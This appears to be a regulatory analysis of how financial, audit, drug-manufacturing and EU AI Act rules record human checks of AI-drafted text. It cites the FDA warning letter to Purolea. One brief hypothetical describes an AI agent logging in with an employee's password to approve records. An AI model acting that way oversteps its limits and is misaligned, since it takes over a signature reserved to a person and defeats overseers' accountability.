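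The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider, including whether a communication contains performance data or comparisons. The 2.1 would therefore count in favour of advance approval, but the firm could still decide against it. For AI-written material, FINRA adds that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool.

This would probably leave less evidence about individual documents. The notice does not discuss any change to the paragraph that lists what firms must record. If that paragraph stays as it is, an inspector who asks about an exempted fact sheet would find the name of the person who prepared or distributed it, but no approver. If an assistant wrote the text and software sent it out, the person named might be someone who set up the system months earlier. The firm's evidence that it followed its procedures might be training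 certificates and a quarterly sample that did not include the fact sheet.

There is still a good argument for the change. A principal who no longer has to approve hundreds of routine posts has more time to compare the 2.1 with its source, which is worth more than signing many approvals. FINRA concedes that oversight of some communications may fall but expects no material loss of protection for investors. Its case would be stronger if firms had to record what a principal checked in the communications that still needed approval, but the notice doesn't propose that.

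A companion change would let firms publish fund comparisons that use their own categories and then file them with FINRA within 10 business days. Firms now have to file them before publication and wait. FINRA found fault with 176 of the 1,315 comparisons it received from 2023 to 2025, about 13%. It acknowledges that investors might act on misleading information before anyone corrected it, but considers the risk low.

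The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA does not appear to have taken any further step by early December, and it would need the SEC's approval to change the rule.

### Evidence of a supervisor's review

If an employee emails the 2.1 to ten clients, the email counts as correspondence, so it doesn't need advance approval and falls under FINRA's *3110. Supervision* instead. Brokerages must have procedures for a registered principal to review certain correspondence and internal messages. Each review must leave written evidence identifying the reviewer, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issues. Under the rule, "[m]erely opening a communication is not sufficient review," which is relevant to designers of AI logging systems.

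A log of which files a supervisor opened is therefore not enough. But the rule doesn't specify what a reviewer must do beyond opening the message, or require a note of what they did. Suppose the supervisor checks the 2.1 against the fund's accounts and the index provider's figures and finds it correct. The entry might give the supervisor's name, the email's reference number, the date and the words "no issues". A supervisor who skimmed the email would write the same entry. If the supervisor who checked the figure had instead found that the true margin was 1.2, and treated this as a significant issue, the firm would have to record what it did next. Records kept under Rule 3110 can thus provide a fairly good history of the serious errors that reviewers caught, but very little about the figures they confirmed.

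Two other requirements of the rule are useful for claim-level records. The firm's records must show who prepared and who reviewed each outgoing email. Its procedures must also generally prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities. Firms too small to manage this are excepted but must document why. A supervisor who prompted the assistant should therefore not be the only person to review the result.

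However, firms don't have to review every message. Beyond certain compulsory subjects, they can use risk-based methods to decide which messages to review, and principals can delegate parts of the work as long as they remain responsible for it. For internal messages, the compulsory subjects are those that other FINRA rules or the securities laws require firms to review. The analyst's memo about the smaller broker might not fall under any of them, in which case the firm chose to have the supervisor approve it.

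### Banks' records of model testing

Banks test and document the models they use to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2026 the three main federal banking regulators revised their guidance on this work, as announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The revision replaced guidance from 2011, under which people independent of a model's developers examined its design, monitored its performance and compared its results with actual outcomes. Banks were also expected to document each model well enough for an outsider to understand how it worked and where it might fail.

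These records describe the model and don't include an entry for each number it produces, which is reasonable for a credit model that scores a million applications. The newer guidance is also less strict than a rule. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only for poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

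The guidance doesn't cover writing assistants in any case, because the OCC excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving." According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems. For now, a bank whose assistant writes the sentence about the fund can't use this guidance to decide what to document.

Extending the guidance to assistants would help, but only partly. Suppose a bank tested its assistant and found that it reported 98% of figures correctly. If errors were independent, the probability that a fact sheet with 40 figures had no errors would be 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. The bank could then expect a mistake in more than half of such fact sheets, which is a strong reason to check them, but it could not determine from the test whether the 2.1 was one of the mistakes.

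### What an auditor has to write down

The rules for auditors are much more demanding. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American listed companies and mutual funds. Its standard AS 1215, *Audit Documentation*, requires auditors to record the procedures they performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. The file must show who did the work, when they finished, who reviewed it and when. If the auditor inspected documents, the file must identify them, for instance by invoice number, or describe how they were selected precisely enough for someone else to find them.

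Under the standard, a file is sufficient if an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand all this from it. If the file has no trace of a procedure, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence of having performed it, and an oral explanation alone isn't enough. Under amendments adopted in 2024, auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of issuing their report. They must keep it for seven years. Once the file is complete, they may not delete anything from it, and any addition must include a date, a name and a reason.

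A mutual fund's audited accounts include its total return for the year, so the auditor may well have tested the 9.4%. The working paper might show that a named junior recalculated the return from the fund's share values and distributions, traced those inputs to the accounting records, and found no discrepancy, and that a manager reviewed the work a week later. This is effectively a verification record. It would also show that the 9.4% is net of fees, because the calculation uses share values from which the fund has already deducted its expenses. But the index's return is not normally part of the audited accounts, so the auditor's file would support the 9.4% and probably contain nothing on the 7.3% or the gap between the two returns.

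Auditors also test samples. If they inspect 60 invoices out of 10,000, the file has no evidence of a check on the other 9,940, but it records how they chose the 60, so an inspector can judge whether the choice was reasonable. The brokerage could have done the same with the memo by checking the $410,000 and the $250,000 and noting that it had not checked the rest. An experienced analyst who had never seen the memo could then have learned from the file who compared the minimum with the rule, and when.

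AS 1215 has no exception for work done with AI. If an assistant extracts the renewal dates from 200 leases and the auditor relies on them as evidence, the file still has to identify the leases and show who reviewed the work. In July 2024 the PCAOB's staff reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that the firms stressed human supervision. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issued guidance on AI in audits that covers how to document the tools. Its accompanying review of the six largest firms found that they were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality.

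## What do pharmaceutical quality rules require when an assistant writes the text?

Drug manufacturers, like auditors, have long had to name the people who check their work. A second person must check and sign important records, whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the text. But one signature usually covers a whole record or production step, so an inspector can tell who checked a document but seldom which statements that person compared with a source.

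In a hypothetical example, a factory holds a liquid medicine in a chilled tank overnight. The temperature rises above the procedure's limit, and an employee asks an assistant to draft the deviation report. The draft reads: "The solution reached 9.4 °C and stayed above the 8 °C limit for 35 minutes. Stability data show that the product tolerates 10 °C for an hour, so the deviation did not affect the batch." The reading, the duration and the limit are correct. The stability study exists, but the laboratory tested an older formulation, so it doesn't support the conclusion. The quality unit will rely on the draft's two sentences when it decides whether to release the batch.

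### Signatures that the American rules already require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the American rules on making medicines, most of which are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The master production and control record is in effect the approved recipe for a medicine, listing the weight of each ingredient, the expected yield, the instructions and the tests. Under eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records*, one person must prepare, date and sign this record, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it.

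An assistant can't be the preparer or the checker, because both must be people. The section doesn't define preparation, so an employee could still sign as the preparer of a recipe that the assistant drafted. It doesn't define "independently" either. A second employee's signature would look the same whether they compared the weights with the development report, which is clearly an independent check, or asked the same assistant whether the weights were right, which isn't one in any useful sense.

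For each batch, the firm copies the recipe, someone must check the copy for accuracy, date it and sign it, and the firm then adds a record of what happened. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978) requires this record to identify the people who performed each significant step and the people who directly supervised or checked it. If automated equipment performed the step, the record must identify the person who checked the equipment's work. This is a helpful precedent for AI because it requires a named person to check a machine's output. However, the rule covers steps in making, packing or holding the drug, such as keeping the solution in the chilled tank, and doesn't cover writing about them afterwards. The batch record would therefore name whoever checked the tank, but might not name anyone who checked the report.

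The rule for laboratories is more specific about what the checker must review. Section 211.194(a), which FindLaw reproduces, requires whoever performed a test to initial or sign for it. A second person must then initial or sign to show that they reviewed the original records "for accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards". A reviewer who had read only an assistant's summary of the test could not honestly sign for that review. Chromatography Online describes effective second-person review as one of the keys to data integrity in a regulated laboratory. Of the provisions in Part 211, this one comes closest to requiring a verification record, because it specifies the tester, the reviewer and the evidence. But the reviewer only has to initial the record, not list the numbers compared or the result of each comparison.

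The deviation report falls mainly under § 211.192 (FDA, 2019). The quality unit must review and approve all production and control records before it releases a batch. The firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy and keep a written record that includes the conclusions and follow-up. An investigation that relied on a study of the wrong formulation would probably not count as thorough. The section therefore requires careful work on the stability claim, but it doesn't require a note that anyone opened the study.

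FDA's guidance on data integrity, as copied in Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance*, groups the rules on reviewing records by the verbs they use. One group requires firms to have records "reviewed," and another requires them to have records "checked," "verified," or "reviewed." A firm could use any of these words to mean comparing a record with its source or reading it carefully, which are very different kinds of evidence.

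### What an electronic signature must show

Most large manufacturers now sign electronically. Part 11 of the same title, which dates from 1997, sets the conditions under which FDA treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper records and handwritten signatures. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, so, as with a brokerage's prompts, it is unclear whether the employee's exchange with the assistant is a record. Part 211 doesn't mention prompts, and a firm could argue that the exchange only helped prepare the report.

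Section 11.10(e) of the 2024 edition of Part 11 (FDA, 2024) requires systems to have secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of operators' entries, and later changes must not hide earlier entries. If the employee pastes the draft into the firm's quality software at 14:05, the audit trail will show that the employee created the report at 14:05. If a colleague changes "an hour" to "30 minutes" the next day, the trail will preserve both versions. But it will contain nothing about the assistant, and an inspector would naturally assume that the employee wrote the text. A firm could connect the assistant to the quality software so that the history began with the prompt, but Part 11 doesn't explicitly require this.

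Under § 11.50, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". When an employee adopts a draft written entirely by the assistant, "responsibility" would be more accurate than "authorship". Because the four meanings are only examples, a firm could also define narrower ones, such as "compared with the sensor log". That would be an easy improvement, since the software already has a field for the signature's meaning.

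Section 11.70 requires the signature to be linked to the record so that nobody can easily copy it onto a different document. The link is to the whole record, so if the deviation report contains 30 claims, the signature covers all 30, including any the signer skipped.

Part 11 also prevents an assistant from signing. An electronic signature must be unique to one individual, and only that person may use it. An AI agent that logged in with an employee's password and clicked "approve" would therefore put the firm in breach, even if the employee had told it to. Firms must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign, so the employee would still be responsible for the claim about stability even though the assistant wrote it.

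### Testing ALCOA+ on a drafted sentence

Inspectors in America and Europe judge records by the ALCOA+ principles. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. National inspectorates agree on common standards through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Its *Chapter 4*, a 2025 draft of European guidance on documentation, adds "traceable" and defines all ten terms. The definitions work well for a temperature reading but are harder to apply to a sentence an assistant writes about that reading.

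A record is attributable if a reader can identify "the individual or computerised system" that performed the task, and when. The draft therefore allows a firm to attribute a sentence to software. To be useful, the entry would have to include the model's version, since "the AI assistant" may refer to several models over a year. It would also have to distinguish the system that wrote the sentence from the employee who adopted it, because an audit trail that names only the employee meets the wording of the principle but misidentifies who wrote the text.

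The original record is the first capture of the information. For the 9.4 °C reading, that is the sensor's electronic log, and the assistant's sentence is a copy that someone can check against the log. For the wording of the sentence, it is the assistant's output before anyone edited it, which the firm may have deleted. A firm needs both originals to find out whether an error came from the sensor, the assistant or a later edit. If an assistant invents a figure, the only original is its own output, so asking an employee to find the original of each claim is a good way to catch inventions.

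That test wouldn't catch the error in this report, because the stability study is real and contains the figures the assistant used. Someone would have to read the study closely enough to notice which formulation it covers.

The requirement that records be "contemporaneous" creates a less obvious problem. The draft of Chapter 4 says records should show what people decided and why, including "what influenced the decision at that time". If a manager decides on Monday that a batch is fine and asks the assistant on Wednesday to write a justification, the assistant will write a persuasive one, which may cite a study the manager had never heard of on Monday. The report would have an accurate timestamp but give a false account of how the firm reached its decision. People could always do this without AI, but an assistant makes it much faster.

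Accuracy means a truthful representation of facts. The draft lists ways to achieve it, such as calibrated equipment, validated software, trained staff, and procedures for reviewing data. These make errors less likely, but a firm can't use them to show that the sentence about stability is accurate. The definition describes how good a record should be, and the list of ten principles doesn't include "verified".

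The other requirements mostly concern storage and form. An assistant's prose is nearly always readable, but the draft also requires records to be unambiguous, and "briefly exceeded the limit" is ambiguous. Records must also be consistent in units and rounding, so text that changes 9.4 °C to "about 9 °C" would fail. A complete record contains everything critical to recreating the event, along with relevant metadata such as times and versions. This could be read to include the prompt and the source passages, although the level of detail required depends on how critical the information is. If those items are part of the record, they must also be enduring and available, so a chat history that disappears after 30 days would not qualify. The draft would require firms to keep batch documents for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer.

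The new principle, "Traceable", is the closest to claim provenance. It means that recorded identifiers let someone follow the history, changes and location of data. A report that cited the study by number and page would meet it. The quality unit could then find the mistake in minutes, but only if someone there followed the reference.

### The warning letter to Purolea

FDA applied these rules to AI-written documents in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, a warning letter of 2 April 2026. FDA had inspected Purolea's homeopathic drug factory in Livonia, Michigan, over three days in October 2025. The company told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records.

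FDA objected because the company had not reviewed the AI-written documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules, not because it had used AI. In its letter, FDA said this violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. FDA did not cite § 211.186, which requires a second person to check master records, although the company had used AI to write such records.

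The letter also describes what it calls overreliance on AI. Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the owner said the company hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

By the owner's account, the error was an omission, which a record based on claims can miss. An employee could have checked every sentence of the AI's procedures against a source and kept a perfect record of the results, and the company would still have sold drugs made by an unvalidated process. To catch an omission, someone has to start from the regulation and look for each of its requirements in the documents. For instance, a reviewer can check a master record for each of the nine kinds of information that Section 211.186 requires. A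 firm could record that work by treating "these procedures cover everything Part 211 requires" as one more claim, with the regulation as the evidence. The checker would need to know the regulation well, and Purolea evidently had no one who did.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Read literally, this requirement is broader than § 211.22(c), which concerns procedures and specifications. It would cover the deviation report about the chilled tank, as well as a chat reply about how often to clean a mixer if the firm meant to act on it.

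But FDA does not prescribe how to record the clearance. The letter does not mention listing claims, citing sources, or keeping prompts and model versions. A quality manager who signed the last page of a 40-page AI-written procedure would seem to have left the record that the letter requires. The signature would not show whether the company had made sure the text was accurate, which the letter also requires.

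The case is also a poor guide to how FDA would treat a well-run company, because Purolea's other failures were so serious that FDA could easily have written the letter if the company had never used AI. The inspector found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outside when open. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at high risk of a contaminant that had caused lethal poisonings elsewhere, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

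A warning letter also applies existing law to one company and creates no new rule. But its interpretation of § 211.22(c) doesn't depend on the insects. A large manufacturer with a clean factory would have the same legal problem if its quality unit approved assistant-written procedures without reading them.

### Europe's current rules and the 2025 drafts

European manufacturers follow the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, in which Annex 11 covers computer systems. Under the current version, from 2011, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, building an audit trail into a system, and should document the reason for any change to relevant data. When staff enter critical data by hand, a second operator or validated electronic means should also check its accuracy. If the employee typed the assistant's 9.4 °C into the batch record, the number would already need this additional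 check.

In July 2025 the European Commission published for comment drafts of a revised Annex 11, a revised Chapter 4 on documentation, and a new Annex 22 on AI. European inspectors had written the drafts with PIC/S. The Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists aims that include stronger controls on audit trails and electronic signatures, and procedures for human review of AI "when necessary".

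The draft of Annex 11 is much stricter about audit trails than the 2011 text. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* notes that the draft makes them mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. Under PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the trail should record who made a change, when they made it, and the old and new values, and the software should prompt the user for the reason. No user should be able to edit the trail. People who weren't involved in the work should review the trail, normally before the firm releases the batch. The results of the review should be available to the Qualified Person, the expert who certifies each batch in the EU.

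In the example, an employee who found the mistake about the formulation would delete the sentence, and the software would prompt for a reason. "Study covers the old formulation", recorded with a name and time, would be an excellent entry. But an employee who checked the 9.4 °C against the sensor log and found it correct would change nothing, so the audit trail would have no record of the check. FINRA's supervision rule has the same weakness, because the evidence it produces is mostly about errors people caught.

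Two other parts of the draft fit AI less well. Its audit trail is meant to log "all manual user interactions". An agent that wrote directly into the quality system might not count as a manual user, although a firm could give it its own account and log it anyway. For data that staff enter by hand, the 2011 text calls for an additional check on accuracy, while the draft calls for software that tests whether the entry is plausible, for example within an expected range. This looks weaker for catching an assistant's mistakes. If the assistant had misread 9.4 °C as 7.4 °C, the wrong number would have been plausible, and the record would not have shown the deviation.

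The PIC/S draft of Chapter 4 makes the manufacturer accountable for the integrity of any documents, records or data that AI produces or processes, whether the software runs in the factory or on a vendor's servers. The manufacturer should be able to reconstruct all the processing between the raw data and the reported result. That is easy for a spreadsheet average but may be impossible for an assistant's summary, because the same prompt can produce different text the next day. The firm would have to keep the output itself, along with the prompt and the passages given to the model. The draft also has firms treat, at a minimum, all data on which they base quality decisions as raw data. If a firm released a batch based on a stability study, the study's data would therefore count as raw data.

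### Annex 22 and the exclusion of language models

PIC/S's *Annex 22* is the only one of the three drafts that is entirely about AI, but it is mostly about models other than the kind behind AI assistants. It covers models that are trained on data, stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. A typical example would be a camera system that accepts or rejects vials. Generative AI and large language models fall outside its scope and "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A good manufacturing practice (GMP) application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

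Firms could still use language models for non-critical work. Qualified and trained staff would then be responsible for making sure the outputs suited their purpose, and firms could consider the annex's other principles where applicable. The draft doesn't require a record of this review.

When a model gives input to a person's decision, and the firm has tested the model less because a person is involved, the draft annex does specify that "records should be kept from this process". Depending on how critical the process is, "this may imply a consistent review and/or test of every output". The draft also calls for firms to monitor the reviewers' training and consistency, as they would for any manual task. This is sound, since a firm that relies on people to catch a model's errors should have evidence that they do. But the draft doesn't specify what the records should contain. The provision also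 doesn't clearly apply to writing assistants, because the annex excludes them. A firm might therefore have to record an employee's checks of the vial camera's decisions but not of the assistant's sentences.

The provision on confidence scores, which express how likely a model's answer is to be right according to the model, has a similar limit. In testing, the system should, where applicable, "log the confidence score of the model for each prediction or classification outcome". If the score is very low, the firm should consider having the model answer "undecided". A firm that knows how often its vial-inspection camera is wrong at a score of 0.6 can send every vial with that score to a person. A language model's probabilities are for the next token, so a high one may mean only that the phrase is common. An assistant could give the words "Stability data show" a high probability even if the study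 covered the wrong formulation. Even accurate scores come from the model itself, so logging them does not verify the text.

Whether the exclusion applies to the deviation report depends on how "direct" is interpreted. A regulator could argue that the use is critical because the report helps decide whether patients receive the batch, and because any official record affects data integrity. That reading would make almost all writing in a drug factory critical. A manufacturer could answer that the assistant has no direct impact because a person reads and signs the report. The draft rules support the first reading slightly better, since they exclude language models from critical applications without an exception for human review. But a firm that used an assistant only to correct the grammar of a finished report would have a reasonable case that the exclusion does not apply.

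### The dispute over the exclusion

The consultation closed in October 2025. The responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Good manufacturing practice*. EMA is still considering what to do. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice on a risk-based approach, in which firms might use such models if they had suitable "guardrails", meaning controls that block or flag bad output.

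One reason to keep the exclusion is that these models are hard to test. Under Annex 22, a firm should describe all common and rare variations in a model's input and test the model on data that represent them. A firm can do this for photographs of vials, but the input to a deviation report can be anything that goes wrong in a factory, which nobody can list in advance. Test results are even less informative when a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. EMA's questions to the experts also show concern about high-risk areas where a defect is hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. EMA asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

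Those who want the exclusion relaxed can reply that repeatability is a poor test of safety. A firm can set a language model always to choose the most probable token, which makes its output much more repeatable but no truer, so it would repeat the mistake about the stability study every time. Human authors aren't repeatable either, and the rules deal with that by requiring someone else to check what they write. Those who favor relaxing the exclusion can also argue that if an annex bans assistants from deviation reports, some staff will use them anyway and paste in the result, without the firm having any record of it.

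The argument from testing seems decisive for an agent that releases batches or changes process settings by itself. It is weaker for a draft if a person can check every claim against a document before anyone relies on it. For such drafts, it matters more whether the person actually checks, and there is separate evidence about how people review a machine's work. EMA did ask the experts what human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails in place, and whether that oversight would ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability.

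Industry had a large part in the answers. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of three industry bodies as leaders of all six topics on the open first day. The bodies are the Parenteral Drug Association, ISPE, and EFPIA, which represents large drug companies in Europe. The agenda allows 35 minutes for the presentation on human oversight and 75 for the one on validation. EMA also invited academics and regulators, and its drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

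The timetable has slipped since a trade analysis, *Annex 11 Draft* (2025), expected final versions of all three documents from 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June 2026 meeting, give early 2027 for the publication of Annex 22 but don't specify whether that will be the final text or another draft. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) reports only that drafting continues on Annex 11 and Chapter 4. European inspectors will work from the 2011 text of Annex 11 until a revised version takes effect. The EU AI Act is a separate law with its own logging provisions.

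### Who would sign the deviation report

Suppose the report about the chilled tank goes through the quality system with the mistake still in it, and both the American rules and the European drafts apply. The file would contain quite a few people's names.

| Provision | Whom the file would name | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| § 211.186 | A preparer and an independent checker | The recipe, including any temperature limit in it |
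| § 211.188(b)(11) | The operator and whoever supervised or checked the step | The overnight holding in the tank |
| § 211.192 | The approver in the quality unit | The batch record and the investigation |
| § 211.194(a) | An analyst and a second reviewer, if the laboratory tests the batch | The test results and the original data |
| Part 11 | Anyone who signs electronically | The signed record as a whole, with a stated meaning |
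| Draft Annex 11 | Anyone who changes the report, with the reason | The change |
| Draft Chapter 4 | Whoever authorises the deviation | The departure from the instructions |
| Draft Annex 22 | Nobody in particular | The suitability of the assistant's output, if the use is allowed |

The sensor log and the signatures would give an inspector good evidence about the tank. The log would confirm the 9.4 °C and the 35 minutes, and two people would have signed for the recipe. If the laboratory had tested the batch after the deviation, two more people would have initialed the results, which might have shown whether the medicine was still sound, regardless of what the assistant wrote about the older study.

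If the firm skipped the test and relied on the study, its evidence would be much weaker. The employee would have signed for authorship or responsibility, and the quality unit for approval. Their signatures would cover the sentence about stability but would not show whether anyone had opened the study. An inspector who opened it could see the mismatch and find that the firm's investigation had not been thorough, which would violate § 211.192 even though all the signatures were in place.

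The study's file might be faultless. The analyst who ran the tests would have initialled each one, and a second person would have reviewed the original data for accuracy and completeness. They would have been right to sign, because the older formulation did tolerate 10 °C for an hour. The assistant made the mistake when it applied their result to a different product, and no rule in the table requires a separate signature for that step.

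## What do AI laws require to be logged?

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only from AI systems it classes as high-risk, and few assistants that draft text are in that class. The requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The log has to name the people who checked a result only if the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Another part of the Act, which has applied since August 2026, gives firms a reason to fact-check some of the AI text they publish, because text that a person has properly reviewed doesn't need an AI label.

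The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides its duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Suppose a software company supplies a European bank with a system for assessing mortgage applications. The system reads an applicant's payslips, reports an income of €52,000, and calculates a credit score from that figure. The payslips add up to €52,000, but the total includes a one-off bonus of €9,000, which the bank's lending policy excludes. The bank relies on the score and approves the mortgage.

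### Which workplace systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and recruiting staff. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including those on lifts and medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

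| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a person's mortgage application | Yes | Annex III covers individuals' creditworthiness |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Prices a person's life insurance | Yes | Annex III covers life and health insurance |
| Prices car insurance | No | Annex III doesn't mention it |
| Detects financial fraud | No | Annex III exempts it from the entry on credit |
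| Drafts a memo on another broker's capital | No | The memo assesses a company, not a person |
| Drafts a deviation report in a drug factory | No | Annex I doesn't include the laws on medicines |

A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes systems provided for in EU law to calculate banks' and insurers' capital requirements. In drug manufacturing, any EU limits on language models would have to come from the manufacturing rules, such as the limits that draft Annex 22 proposes.

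The classification depends on the provider's intended use, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general writing assistant isn't high-risk merely because a loan officer could paste payslips into it. But if the bank adopted the assistant as its tool for scoring applicants, Article 25 would make the bank the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's logging duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original supplier to cooperate in such cases and share its technical documentation. A supplier can avoid this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general assistants therefore have a reason to include this in their terms, and a bank that ignored it would have to build the logging without their help.

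A system with a use listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. According to AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, guidance from a Slovenian regulator, this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that sorted the payslips by date might therefore qualify, but not software that estimated the applicant's ability to repay. A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see it. The boundary is still uncertain enough that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) have separate sections on credit and insurance.

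### What Article 12 requires of a log

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
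- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The article lists specific events to log only for remote biometric identification. For the mortgage system, a provider would probably log when the system read the payslips, which version of the model ran, and what income and score it reported. Suppose the system began counting bonuses as regular pay after an update. The provider could use these logs to find out when the problem started and which applicants it affected. But if a loan officer also opened the payslips and noticed the bonus, the article doesn't clearly require the log to show that.

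*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs alone don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI do high-risk work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which don't show up in a list of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. The paper therefore proposes a minimum record of the interaction between the person and the system.

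This is good practical advice, but it is harder to defend as a reading of the law. Article 12 requires traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and a loan officer reading a payslip is not part of how the system functions. The best textual support for the paper's view is that deployers need logs to monitor the system. A bank can monitor a scoring system much better if it knows how often its staff reject the scores. But a provider could meet that need by logging the rejections, without recording what staff looked at before they accepted a score.

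### The one log that must name the checkers

Article 12(3) sets a stricter minimum for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing, for example, their faces on camera with a database. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people involved in verifying the result. Article 14(5), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

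Suppose a bank uses such a system, where the law allows it, to recognise known fraudsters who enter its branches. When the camera matches a visitor to a photograph in the database, the log would link the claim that the visitor is a particular person to the image and database behind it, and to the names of the two people who must check the match before the bank acts. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a verification record, but its list of what to log doesn't include the time of the check, what the checkers compared or what each concluded.

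The provision is narrow. It doesn't cover a banking app that compares a customer's selfie with a passport, because the Act excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Police and border authorities need no two-person check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act has no equivalent provision for text, or for the mortgage system's statement about income. Other providers can argue on good legal grounds that their logs don't have to name the checkers, because the legislators wrote that requirement for only one kind of system.

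### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 19 sets out the provider's duty (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) sets out the deployer's (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act lets other EU or national laws, in particular data protection law, set a different period.

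A six-month minimum is short for a mortgage that may run for 25 years, but it matters less to banks than to other companies. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law would determine the retention period. A drug manufacturer that used AI to rank job applicants would have no such rule. It might decide that six months was appropriate and delete the logs before a rejected applicant took it to court.

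The limit to logs "under their control" matters when the system runs on a vendor's servers. If the bank can see only the scores and the software company holds the other logs, each has to keep its own set. Two years later, an inspector might need both sets to find out where the €52,000 came from. The bank could solve this with a contract that requires the software company to give it copies of the logs.

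Deployers must also monitor how a high-risk system operates, but the Act treats a financial institution as having done so if it complies with the governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplication, but the Act therefore adds little to a bank's existing records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

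### Human oversight without a record of it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must allow the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's limits, interpret and reject its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

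These provisions would help the loan officer in the example. The software company would have to explain how the system treats bonuses if that was one of its known limits, and the bank would have to give the officer authority to reject the score. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record that the officer used this authority, or that the officer opened the payslips before accepting the score. A bank could meet the design and staffing requirements and still have no evidence of how the officer oversaw this mortgage decision.

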